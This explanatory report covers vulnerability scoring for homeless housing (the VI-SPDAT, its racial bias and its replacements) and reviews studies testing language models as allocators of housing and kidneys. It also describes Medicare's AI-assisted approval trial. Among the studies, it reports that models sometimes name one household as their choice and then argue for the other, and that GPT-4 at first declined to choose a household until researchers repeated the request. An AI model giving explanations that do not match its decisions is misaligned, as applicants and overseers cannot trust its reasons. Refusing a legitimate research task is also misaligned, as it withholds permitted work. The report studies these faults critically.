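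In 2008 the federal housing department, HUD, began to require centralised intake and a standard assessment for one grant programme. In 2012 its regulations extended the centralised intake requirement to the local networks it funds. HUD wanted the most vulnerable people to come first but left each network to decide how to measure vulnerability. OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released the VI-SPDAT in 2013, and by 2015 communities in at least 39 states were using it. It was free, required no training and was already built into many local databases.

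Moses and Oliva consider vulnerability scoring a step forward despite its faults, because it meant asking everyone the same questions and aiming help at those in greatest need. They argue that caseworkers without training or rules can act on their biases unchecked.

### Seventeen points

The single-adult version of OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015) has 27 questions and is meant to take less than seven minutes. The interviewer asks for "yes", "no" or one-word answers, and the person can refuse any question. Nobody checks the answers against records. Suppose Brandt, the man in the night shelter, takes it twice, once admitting his drinking and once hiding it.

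| Part | Maximum | What earns a point | Brandt's situation | Open | Hiding his drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older | He is 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping outside the shelter system; a year of homelessness, or four spells in three years | He sleeps in a shelter, and this is his fourth spell | 1 | 1 |
| Risks | 4 | Four contacts with emergency services or police in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation | Two ambulance trips to an emergency department, and a beating | 2 | 2 |
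| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble meeting basic needs; a relationship breakdown that led to homelessness | He owes a landlord money and has nothing to fill his days | 2 | 2 |
| Health | 6 | Physical illness; drink or drugs; mental illness; all three together; medication problems; homelessness caused by abuse or trauma | He has heart disease, depression that makes it hard to live alone, and a drinking problem that cost him his last flat | 4 | 2 |
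| **Total** | **17** | | | **9** | **7** |

People who score 0 to 3 are recommended no housing help. Those who score 4 to 7 are assessed for rapid rehousing, which is short-term help with rent, and those who score 8 or more are assessed for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with long-term support. If Brandt hides his drinking, he loses one point for the drinking and another for having all three kinds of health problem, which leaves him below the 8 points needed to be assessed for a permanent home.

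Each item is worth one point, so fatal liver disease adds as much to a person's score as having no enjoyable activities.

### Asking and answering the questions

Los Angeles adopted the questionnaire in 2013, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023). The city and county's homelessness agency, LAHSA, told case managers not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring, so that people would not feel treated as numbers. Chantel Jones, who was living in a shelter on Skid Row, learned that she had scored too low for housing and kept asking her case manager why. She says in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* that he didn't know.

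A couple of years later, a case manager whom Jones trusted more went through the questions with her again. She revealed more about her drinking and mental health, scored higher, and moved into a studio flat about a year after that. Her extra time in the shelter may also have raised her score. But she had good reason to be guarded the first time, because people don't usually tell an official about drugs or the police if they don't know the answer could help them.

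Many had also learned from experience to hide such things. Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, quote an assessor from an earlier study in Minnesota who used to advise clients to appear free of problems so that programmes would take them. The assessor said, "Now we're asking people to be super honest."

Case managers, unlike their clients, knew how the answers were scored. Evelin Montoya, who matched people to vacant homes in Los Angeles, told The Markup that her team started with people who scored 17, 16 or 15. She said some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". Others were a week into their first social services job and had no training. A person's chances of getting housing could therefore still depend on their case manager, which was one of the problems a standard questionnaire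 was supposed to solve.

Staff also openly worked around the score. Hazel Lopez, who directed coordinated entry at a Los Angeles charity, described a client with terminal cancer who might not have scored highly because they had not been homeless for long. In such cases, her organisation asked LAHSA directly for help. Like exceptions to the liver score, these requests work best for people whose advocates are good at making them.

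*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews by Karusala and colleagues with policymakers and caseworkers, who had mixed feelings about the questionnaire's objectivity. Scores varied with the client's mood, their trust in the caseworker and how well the interviewer prompted them. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, the interview took 45 minutes rather than seven, and former clients told focus groups that it was long and detailed and risked reviving old traumas.

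### Why the questionnaire lost its standing

In 2019 Wilkey and colleagues, at the consultancy C4 Innovations, analysed assessments from the Portland, Seattle, Tacoma and Roanoke areas. Tacoma's county used a modified form, so the pooled figures cover only the other three. Among single adults, about 35% of white people and 31% of people of colour scored 8 or more. The odds ratio was 0.76, which means that people of colour had 24% lower odds of such a score, although the report incorrectly describes them as 32% less likely to get one. Among families there was no significant difference between the two groups.

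Wilkey and colleagues compared 16 items. White single adults were more likely to earn a point on eight of them, including substance use and mental health. People of colour were more likely to earn a point on three, which covered sleeping outside the shelter system, lacking fulfilling activities and having trouble with basic needs.

The Markup then used public records requests to obtain more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys going back to 2016. In every year, white people scored in the highest-priority group more often. These are the shares for 2021.

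| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

A group's lower scores could reflect bias or lower average vulnerability. To tell which, researchers had to find out what happened to people after they were scored. A team from the University of Southern California and UCLA did this for adults in Los Angeles in *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023). The team and its community advisers defined vulnerability as the risk of events such as jail, hospital admission, a psychiatric hold or death. Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to suffer such an event, which is much stronger evidence of bias than the gap in scores alone.

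It is harder to say how many people missed out on a home because of this. The Markup's data did not link scores to placements. A 2018 LAHSA report had also found that Black people were slightly over-represented in the agency's permanent housing programmes, and Latino people slightly under-represented, compared with their shares of the homeless population.

The score was also poor at identifying vulnerable people of any race. The CESTTRR team found it not much better than a random guess. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, told The Markup that its predictions were "like flipping a coin", and suggested that Black people might be more reluctant to describe their dealings with doctors and the police. Moses and Oliva cite one study in which the youth version did predict who would become homeless again, and another in which the adult version did not.

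*Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025), a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC, describes a study of Utah records from 2014 to 2022. The study found that repeat scores agreed better when the same provider did both interviews than when different providers did them. Agreement also weakened as the time between interviews grew, most sharply when six months to a year had passed. Part of that decline may reflect real changes in people's lives, which would be a reason to reassess them more often rather than a fault in the questions.

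The study also found that answers to different questions on the short questionnaire did not correlate well, while those on the longer assessment from which it was partly derived did. This is less serious than the disagreement between interviewers. A list of separate misfortunes can be useful even if people with heart disease are no more likely than others to owe money, but disagreement between interviewers could move someone like Brandt across the line when nothing about him had changed.

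OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the questionnaire. It agreed that the questionnaire was not designed with racial equity in mind, but said that whenever it tried to include race in the criteria, it was advised that doing so would violate fair housing law. It also argued that communities had misused a quick first screening as a full assessment, and had used the score to make decisions that it was supposed to inform. Community Solutions had warned in 2016 of a "Robot Trap", the belief that a score could replace human judgement.

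The defence is partly convincing, since a high score was supposed to lead to a fuller assessment. But the form lists "no housing intervention" as the recommendation for anyone with three points or fewer, and a busy agency could easily treat that as a decision. OrgCode accepts that giving the tool away without requiring training may have been a mistake.

Some communities had already stopped using the questionnaire. Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, suspended it in March 2020, five months after the C4 report. Its notice, *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used*, cites that report and feedback from assessors and the community. Staff there now screen people by disability, chronic homelessness and months spent homeless, according to the county's *Dropping racially biased tool create more equitable access to services*. These criteria require fewer intimate questions, though counting months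 partly returns to ranking people by how long they have waited. King County, which includes Seattle, dropped the questionnaire in February 2022 after complaints that it was invasive and traumatising (announced in Bitfocus' *King County HMIS News*, 2022).

The change has been slow elsewhere. The Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care, which covers much of Ohio outside its big cities, announced a replacement for the VI-SPDAT only in May 2025 (*Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement*, 2025). Santa Clara County in California seems to be keeping the tool, since Bitfocus' *Spanish Forms & Manuals*, a page of intake forms for the county, lists versions updated in June 2025.

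### Forecasts from county records

Allegheny County replaced the questionnaire in August 2020 with a predictive score that needs no interview. Three models use county records, such as those on jail, courts, child welfare, health care and past homelessness. They do not use race. The models estimate a person's chance of each of three outcomes in the next 12 months: a jail stay, a publicly funded admission for mental illness or addiction, and four or more publicly funded emergency visits. The county combines the results into one score from 1 to 10.

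Some people have too few records for this to work, such as those who have just moved to the county or who avoided services while fleeing a violent partner. Staff ask them a shorter set of the old questions, and the higher of the two scores counts. Evans would probably get this backup interview.

Cheng and colleagues compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change. They counted people as served once they enrolled with a housing provider, even if they had not moved into a home.

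| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average questionnaire score before the change (out of 16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average records score after the change (out of 10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Ranked by the backup interview after the change | 8.0% | 20.7% |

The new score removed white clients' advantage in scores, but they were still about 1.2 times as likely as Black clients to be served, as they had been before the change. Who got served was hardly related to the new score before the change but closely related to it afterward, so staff did not ignore it.

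The backup interview accounts for much of the remaining gap. Among people who took it, 30% of white clients and 15% of Black clients got a place, while white and Black clients ranked from records alone got places at about the same rate. White clients were twice as likely as Black clients to take the interview because the county had poorer data on them. They were also more likely to be disabled or to have been homeless for a long time, which makes people eligible for more programmes. The gap therefore does not show that the interview was biased.

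Other changes also occurred in 2020, including the pandemic and the housing policies that came with it. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a real improvement for the Black clients at highest risk.

Similar average scores do not prove that the new method is fair, because the models forecast contact with jails and hospitals rather than need. If the police arrest Black residents more readily, some of that difference will appear in the model as higher risk, and unequal policing could then be the reason the averages are similar. Someone who is ill but stays away from hospitals may be scored as low risk. Cheng and colleagues cite interviews by Kuo and colleagues that raised doubts about whether such records and outcomes capture homeless people's urgent needs and experiences.

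### A shorter questionnaire in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles researchers kept the interview but changed the questions and the scoring. Their first statistical version was so short that community advisers thought it left out important matters. The final version has 19 questions. An advisory board, made up largely of people who had been homeless, reworded most of them to make them clearer and less distressing. Staff are not supposed to ask them at a first meeting. By the team's measures, accuracy rose by 11%, bias against Black clients fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, and bias against Latino clients fell from 3.2% to 0.2%.

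Those figures come from reweighting answers to the old questions. The new wording was meant to change how people answer, so the gains might not carry over exactly. The researchers recommended regular checks. They had tried the new form with 18 case managers and 49 clients, who mostly liked it, but the pilot was too small to show whether the form ranked people more accurately.

They also distinguished measuring vulnerability fairly from sharing out homes fairly. In June 2023, soon after the project ended, Los Angeles changed how it shared out homes but kept using the old questionnaire. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) made a score of 8 the threshold for adults. Staff ranked people above the threshold mainly by how long they had been homeless or enrolled in a programme. People who scored lower could still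 qualify if staff put their case forward at a meeting.

For a new building with 50 flats, the guidance told staff to invite 100 people to apply, and the landlord processed the applications in the order they arrived. Applicants usually also needed an identity document and proof of their social security number. These rules favour people who can find their papers and fill in a form quickly, which the most vulnerable people are often the least able to do.

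Members of the Los Angeles City Council (2025) later complained in a motion that homes often sat empty while higher-scoring people waited for documents, even though lower-scoring people were ready to move in. The council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) on the motion recommended asking officials whether federal rules required the city's way of ranking people by need. A strict ranking by vulnerability can therefore conflict with filling homes quickly, just as a strict match run can conflict with placing an organ before it deteriorates.

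The 19 questions are now the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. The LA County Department of Homeless Services and Housing, which is taking over work from LAHSA, scheduled training sessions on the tool for April 2026. Its flyer, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, describes the tool as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults.

Federal policy has also put the supply of homes in doubt. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop supporting "Housing First", which offers people homes without first requiring treatment or sobriety. In November HUD moved to cap permanent housing at 30% of its main homelessness grants, but a federal judge blocked the plan in December. Such a cap would affect most applicants more than a better questionnaire would, and according to the models of scarcity, it could also magnify the effect of any remaining difference between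 groups' scores.

### Audit, repeal and trust

The VI-SPDAT was easier to criticise than the judgement it replaced because agencies asked everyone the same questions and stored the scores. Researchers could then compare thousands of people across several cities. In St. Louis, by contrast, Pokharel and colleagues had to work out a rule before they could look for exceptions to it.

To evaluate the scoring, The Markup needed people's answers as well as the published form, and the CESTTRR team needed records of what later happened to those people. Anyone reading the form could see that some questions were intrusive, but not whether the total score predicted harm. The team answered this for Los Angeles ten years after the questionnaire was released.

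Once critics had evidence, they could name a particular tool and ask officials to drop it. Hennepin County dropped it within months. Los Angeles took much longer, partly because it had no replacement ready and had to rank people somehow to qualify for federal money.

The people who used the questionnaire did not trust it much. When the CESTTRR team surveyed 45 providers in 2020, only 13% thought it worked very well for white clients and 6% for Black clients. Just over half named clients' trust as a serious difficulty. These answers are poor evidence about whether publishing a rule makes people trust it, because the Los Angeles agency kept the scoring from the people being ranked. The points were available online, but Jones would have had to be told that the questionnaire was scored before she could look them up.

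## Tests of language models as allocators

The VI-SPDAT at least gave the same total whenever someone entered the same answers. An agency could instead give the answers to a language model and ask which household should come first. Researchers have tested models in similar ways on real homelessness assessments and transplant records, and on invented patients who need a kidney. Most of these models are far less capable than today's best, which may no longer have some of the faults the researchers found.

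### Ranking households in St. Louis

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used the questionnaire answers of 1,584 households that sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The study showed a model two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so the study used a random 40% of the pairs, or about 21,000 comparisons for the 325 single adults alone.

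The Rank Centrality method turned these choices into a ranking. It simulates repeated moves from a household that lost a comparison to one that beat it, and ranks highest the households where it spends the most time.

The team did all this twice with each of two models, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Both models were already old, and both were small. The largest models have many times more parameters. The assessments were confidential, so the team used only models it could run on its own computers. A housing agency that wanted to keep its assessments confidential might face the same limit.

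The table gives correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Llama's first ranking and its second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's first ranking and its second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama's two rankings and the VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
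| DeepSeek's two rankings and the VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could have been almost anywhere on its second. The answers that most affected people's rank also differed between runs of the same model, and some of the largest effects came from questions that people had left blank.

The VI-SPDAT questionnaire measured vulnerability poorly, so the models' low agreement with it is not a fault in itself. The instability does not fully explain the low agreement, because DeepSeek's two rankings of single adults agreed moderately with each other but hardly at all with the official score. The instructions may also have contributed, since they mentioned need but did not tell the models to put the most vulnerable household first. A model could therefore have favoured whoever seemed likely to do best in transitional housing. The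 models' rankings also had little correlation (−0.03 to 0.16) with a second official score that St. Louis used.

Pokharel and colleagues also checked the rankings against what caseworkers did. When one single adult had received intensive help and another had not, the VI-SPDAT ranked the first higher about 69% of the time, Llama 62% and DeepSeek 52%, while guessing would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did much better than guessing. Only 68 of the single adults received such help, so the gap between Llama and the VI-SPDAT could be due to chance. Who gets a home also depends on which homes are vacant, which no ranking of households could predict.

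One test compared eight other models, including GPT-4, with members of the public. In an earlier experiment by Kube and colleagues (2022), 458 online workers had chosen which household in each of ten St. Louis pairs should get transitional housing. Some tended to pick the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others the one at lower risk. When the models saw only a forecast of each household's risk, each model also consistently favored either higher-risk or lower-risk households. When they saw only the facts about each household, their approach varied from pair to pair, as people's did, although each model usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again.

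Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models behaved much like lay people. The models' choices did vary in a similar way, but people were split over which household to favour and the models mostly agreed. Given only the forecasts, seven of the eight models favoured the lower-risk household, which federal homelessness policy did not favour. Only GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk household.

### Contradictions within a run and changes between runs

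Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used the same households again to study how an agency could tell whether a model's ranking was reliable. One check is to look for contradictions within a single run. If a model picks Brandt over Evans, Evans over Dunne, and Dunne over Brandt, the choices form a circular triad, and no ranking can be consistent with all three.

Suppose a model makes all ten comparisons between the council's five households.

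| Household | Chosen over | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Castillo | Adeyemi, Brandt, Dunne, Evans | 4 |
| Brandt | Adeyemi, Evans | 2 |
| Evans | Adeyemi, Dunne | 2 |
| Dunne | Brandt | 1 |
| Adeyemi | Dunne | 1 |

There are two circular triads here. One is the example above, and the other consists of Brandt over Adeyemi, Adeyemi over Dunne, and Dunne over Brandt. The coefficient of consistency, which statisticians have used since 1940, compares the number of circular triads, T, with the largest number possible:

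ζ = 1 − T / T_max

For an odd number of households, n, the maximum is n(n² − 1)/24. With five households that is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Castillo clearly comes first, but Brandt and Evans tie for second with two wins each. The finished list would not show that their order depends on how the council breaks the tie.

A coefficient of 0.6 is poor for five households, because random choices would make a quarter of all triads circular on average and give an average coefficient of 0.5. With hundreds of households, random choices would give a coefficient close to zero, so 0.6 would be much more impressive.

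The other check is to rerun everything and compare the two lists. The 2026 study used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

A model can pass either check and fail the other. A program that shuffled the households' names and answered every question from the shuffled list would never contradict itself, but it would produce a new ranking each time. One that always gave the ten answers in the table would produce the same ranking every time, but with the same two contradictions. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither check can detect a bias that never varies. For example, a program that ranked households alphabetically would pass both checks while always putting Evans last.

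The two failures also need different remedies. In a simulation with 30 candidates, the rankings from two runs had a tau of only about 0.55 when each run used a fifth of the possible comparisons, and 1 when both used all of them. The coefficient of consistency stayed at about 0.86. If two rankings differ but each contains few contradictions, the agency may only need more comparisons, but these will not remove the contradictions if there are many.

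The study tested three models, again with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the St. Louis households and 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Each cell gives the coefficient of consistency, then the agreement between two runs.

| | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.85 | Between the other two, highest |
| Families | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
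| Young people | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.90 |

These coefficients mean that roughly 2% to 5% of triads were circular. About 4% to 7% of pairs changed order between runs. Llama had the smallest share of circular triads in every group. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, but its lead was tiny except among families, and each agreement figure comes from only two runs. The results are therefore weak evidence that Qwen is the more stable model, though they are a good reason to check both for circular triads and for changes between runs.

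Pokharel and colleagues also found that the models' contradictions did not become rarer as households were added. Contradictions did become rarer in their simulation, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and so are easy to rank. They conclude that the models' errors follow a different pattern from the simulated ones. But they varied the number of households by drawing random subsets of the same group, and a random subset has on average the same share of circular triads as the whole group, no matter who made the choices. The finding is still useful, because an agency can use a trial with 30 households to estimate how often a model contradicts itself.

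The two studies had the same version of Llama rank the same families, but its answers were much more consistent in the second. In 2025, its two rankings had a correlation of 0.13. In 2026, it scored 0.88 on a measure that usually gives lower figures. The researchers had rewritten the instructions to get more consistent answers. The new instructions defined vulnerability, allowed ties and asked for a short reason, and the researchers also ran the model with very little randomness. They found that asking for a reason made the answers more consistent, and the other changes may have helped too. A household's place on the list evidently depended a great deal on how the researchers set up the task.

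When asked for reasons, a model sometimes named one household as its decision and then argued for the other. The researchers needed a second model to determine which household it had chosen. A council that sent such explanations to applicants might give a flat to Brandt and then send Evans the argument for giving it to her.

### Choosing between kidney patients

*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on real American transplant records. The first task was to judge whether a kidney suited a patient, which required compatible blood types and a difference between donor and patient of no more than 12.5 cm in height and 15 kg in weight. The models were given these criteria and were right 80% to 88% of the time. A few lines of ordinary code would have made no mistakes. Adding worked examples raised Claude's accuracy from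 80% to 87% but cut GPT-4o's from 88% to 75%. The test used only 25 pairs of donors and patients, so the exact figures are unreliable.

The models then ranked 15 suitable patients for each of 20 kidneys. The researchers gave 14 points for first place, 13 for second and so on down to zero, and averaged each patient's points over repeated runs. GPT-4o's rankings varied the most. For one kidney, all three models gave the highest averages to two patients who lived near the donor and the lowest to the only two with blood type AB, who can accept a kidney from a donor of any blood type. There is a case for ranking AB patients lower because they have more compatible donors, and the American lung score also gives points to patients with few compatible donors. But a committee chose and published those points, while Murray and colleagues had to guess the models' reasons from the results.

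When the researchers left blood type, height and weight out of the patient records, GPT-4o and Claude chose disproportionately many women, and Gemini chose disproportionately many men. With the full records, the choices were closer to each group's share of the patients. Proportional selection is not necessarily fair, since one group may have waited longer or be harder to match, but it is worrying that removing three medical facts could shift the balance between men and women.

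Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared nine models' choices with people's, using invented patients. In each question, one kidney could go to either of two patients, described by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependants. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When the patients differed only in dependants, the models no longer usually agreed with most people, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer dependants.

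In a second test, 289 people compared patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. They usually put age first, but could still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. By contrast, the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they had access to their earlier answers and age first when they did not. Their order of priorities therefore depended on a technical setting, whereas anyone drawing up a points table would have to choose an order and defend it.

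Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in almost every kind of case, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, including as a request for more information, made little difference. In the St. Louis comparisons, GPT-4 had at first declined to choose on the grounds that it was not qualified, but the researchers repeated the request until it picked a household.

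A firm answer may be acceptable when a public body wants every tie broken by rule, but it can hide how close a decision was. If Brandt's and Evans's claims are nearly equal and Evans loses a coin toss, she at least knows that nobody found her less deserving, whereas a confident recommendation for Brandt would suggest that somebody did.

Models are sometimes willing to leave an allocation to chance. A later study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), asked 12 models to allocate a kidney between a patient who had done nothing to harm their health and one who drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. The models held the second patient almost exactly as responsible for this behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42 for people. Most people gave the kidney to the first patient, but the models mostly chose at random and rated it unfair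 to let behaviour count. Letting them reason for longer, if anything, made them more likely to choose at random.

The difference may come from the wording. Hosseini and colleagues told the models outright that one patient's behaviour was the reason they had lost out, which may have led the models to treat the case as discrimination. The models were also not clearly wrong, because critics of the Seattle dialysis committee had objected to judging patients by how they lived. Still, a hospital that used such a model would be siding against most people in the original study on a disputed question, and might not realise it.

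Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, can bring a model's choices closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four models on the first 30, and asked them to predict the last ten. The best model, Qwen 3, improved from 58% to 77% correct, or from 45% to 66% when people could also choose to flip a coin. A decision tree, a series of simple questions about the patients, is much easier to inspect and did about as well after training on the same data, with 78% and 64%.

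With fine-tuning, the models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

### When written principles conflict or run out

Instead of training a model on examples, a council could give it written principles. Chatbot developers already do this, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such principles leave open. The study used 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and two sets of paired chatbot replies in which a person had marked the better reply in each pair. GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured, if either.

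To see how their method works, suppose a council has three principles for allocating housing: help people fleeing a violent partner, reward waiting, and favour families with children.

| Choice | Fleeing violence | Waiting | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castillo or Brandt | Neither | Castillo | Castillo | Consensus |
| Evans or Brandt | Evans | Brandt | Neither | Conflict |
| Two single people who applied on the same day, neither fleeing violence | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

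Only agreement among the principles leaves no room for discretion. In the chatbot data, the principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of cases. In the rest, they either agreed or favored no option.

Buyl and colleagues used three measures to study how people and models used this discretion. Arbitrariness is how often a decision-maker goes against a consensus, for instance by choosing Brandt over Castillo. Supremacy is how often one principle wins when it conflicts with another. If fleeing violence conflicts with waiting time in 100 cases, and a decision-maker picks the person fleeing violence in 70 of them, the supremacy of fleeing violence over waiting time is 0.7. The researchers used these results to rank all the principles, much as chess ratings rank players. Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two decision-makers rank in opposite orders.

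People went against the consensus in 29% of such cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9% and 7%, and GPT-4o in less than 1% of cases in each. But GPT-4o had also judged what the principles favoured, so its low figures mostly reflect consistency with its own judgements. The human figures are hard to interpret because nobody had given the participants the 21 principles. They may have had good reasons that were not on the list, just as a housing officer who chose Brandt over Castillo might know something that none of the council's three principles covers.

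GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 ranked between 16% and 53% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from people. Reward models, which are programs that predict people's preferences and are used to train language models, came closer. Those the researchers trained themselves reversed 14% to 21% of pairs. This closer match did not reliably carry over to the two small language models the researchers trained with them, which still reversed 44% to 71% of pairs.

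In a reply that builds on this work, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that a longer list of principles cannot remove the need for judgement. Somebody still has to decide which facts matter, how broadly to read each principle and which one should give way. "Help people who are fleeing a violent partner" does not settle whether Evans still counts after two months on a friend's sofa, or whether she needs a police report. Razeghi makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often such doubts arise. Some principles raise fewer doubts than others. For example, Castillo's 30 months of waiting exceed Brandt's eight on any reading. Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles conflict less often but leave more cases that no principle covers.

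Razeghi also warns that tests with ready-made options can miss what a model does when it writes its own answer. With a real file, an agent might ask Evans for more evidence, give a provisional answer or decline to decide. Razeghi proves that the failure rate in real use can differ from the rate in the test by no more than the model's behaviour differs between the two settings. If the only difference is that in 30% of real cases an agent does something the test did not allow, its failure rate could be up to 30 percentage points higher than in the test. Most of the housing and kidney experiments could miss such behaviour, because they gave the models complete files and a fixed set of answers.

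### Better models and the choice of priorities

Some of the faults in these tests look fixable. Llama's rankings became far more stable even though the model stayed the same. In the kidney questions, describing the second patient first changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice in 36% of cases but never changed the choice of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made the same choices when the researchers shuffled the questions or hid its earlier answers. Mistakes about blood types and body weights should become rarer too, and an agency can avoid them by leaving those checks to ordinary software.

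Agreement with people has not improved in the same way. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra, which is much newer than the models in the ranking studies. Their 150 human participants imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, and judged whether their own share was acceptable or they would rather swap. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching participant 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a small, older model, did so 67% of the time. No model could have reached 100%, because people disagreed with one another. Judging one's own share of treasure is very different from ranking strangers for a home, but the results fit those of Hosseini and colleagues, who found that more reasoning did not bring the models' allocations closer to people's.

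It is also unclear which people a model should agree with. The St. Louis researchers compared their models with an official score, caseworkers and online workers. No model could have matched all three, because the official score barely predicted what caseworkers did for families and young people. Fine-tuning could bring a model closer to any one of them, but somebody would have to choose which. Fine-tuning may also favour the majority within the chosen group. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on people's answers, the models mainly learned to give the most common answer.

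Instructions also involve a choice of priorities. In the 2026 ranking study, a household counted as more vulnerable if it seemed more likely to need homelessness services again within two years, even after getting help now. The team that replaced the VI-SPDAT in Los Angeles instead used the risk of events such as jail, hospital admission and death. Brandt, with his heart disease and ambulance trips, would probably rank higher under the Los Angeles definition than under one based only on whether people return for help. Even if a model applied either definition perfectly, that would not show which one the council should use.

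These choices matter more as models become more consistent. The 2025 rankings were so unstable that a household near the bottom of one list might have been near the top of the next. If a perfectly consistent model gave no weight to the danger from a violent partner, Evans would lose every time, and so would people like her in every city that used the same model with the same instructions.

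## AI agents in public allocation and the law that governs them

As of December 2026, few public bodies let an AI agent decide alone who gets a scarce good. In most current systems, software approves straightforward requests, drafts documents or sorts files, and people remain responsible for refusals. The best-documented case, from American health insurance, shows what can happen when a public body publishes its criteria and pays companies to apply them with AI. It involves no ranked list, because approving one patient's treatment does not take it away from another.

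### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Medicare, which insures Americans who are disabled or at least 65, used to let doctors provide most treatments without asking first. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a six-year trial in six states. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the trial covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as epidural injections for back pain.

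*Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the procedure. A doctor sends the request and medical records to a technology company, which checks them against Medicare's published coverage rules. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company then notifies the doctor and the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment and appeal if Medicare does not pay. CMS lets the companies use anything from machine learning to plain decision rules, so some of these systems may not be AI agents.

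Letting software approve but not refuse protects patients only because Medicare can approve everyone who qualifies. A council with two flats could not do the same, because if its software approved Castillo and Brandt, it would also be refusing another applicant, Evans. To give her the same protection, a person would have to review every choice.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending that the company averts, and reduces the payment if the company's quality scores are poor. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that CMS also withholds payment for any case that a patient wins on appeal. A company can therefore still profit from a wrongful refusal if nobody appeals. The company also supplies the clinicians who review its refusals.

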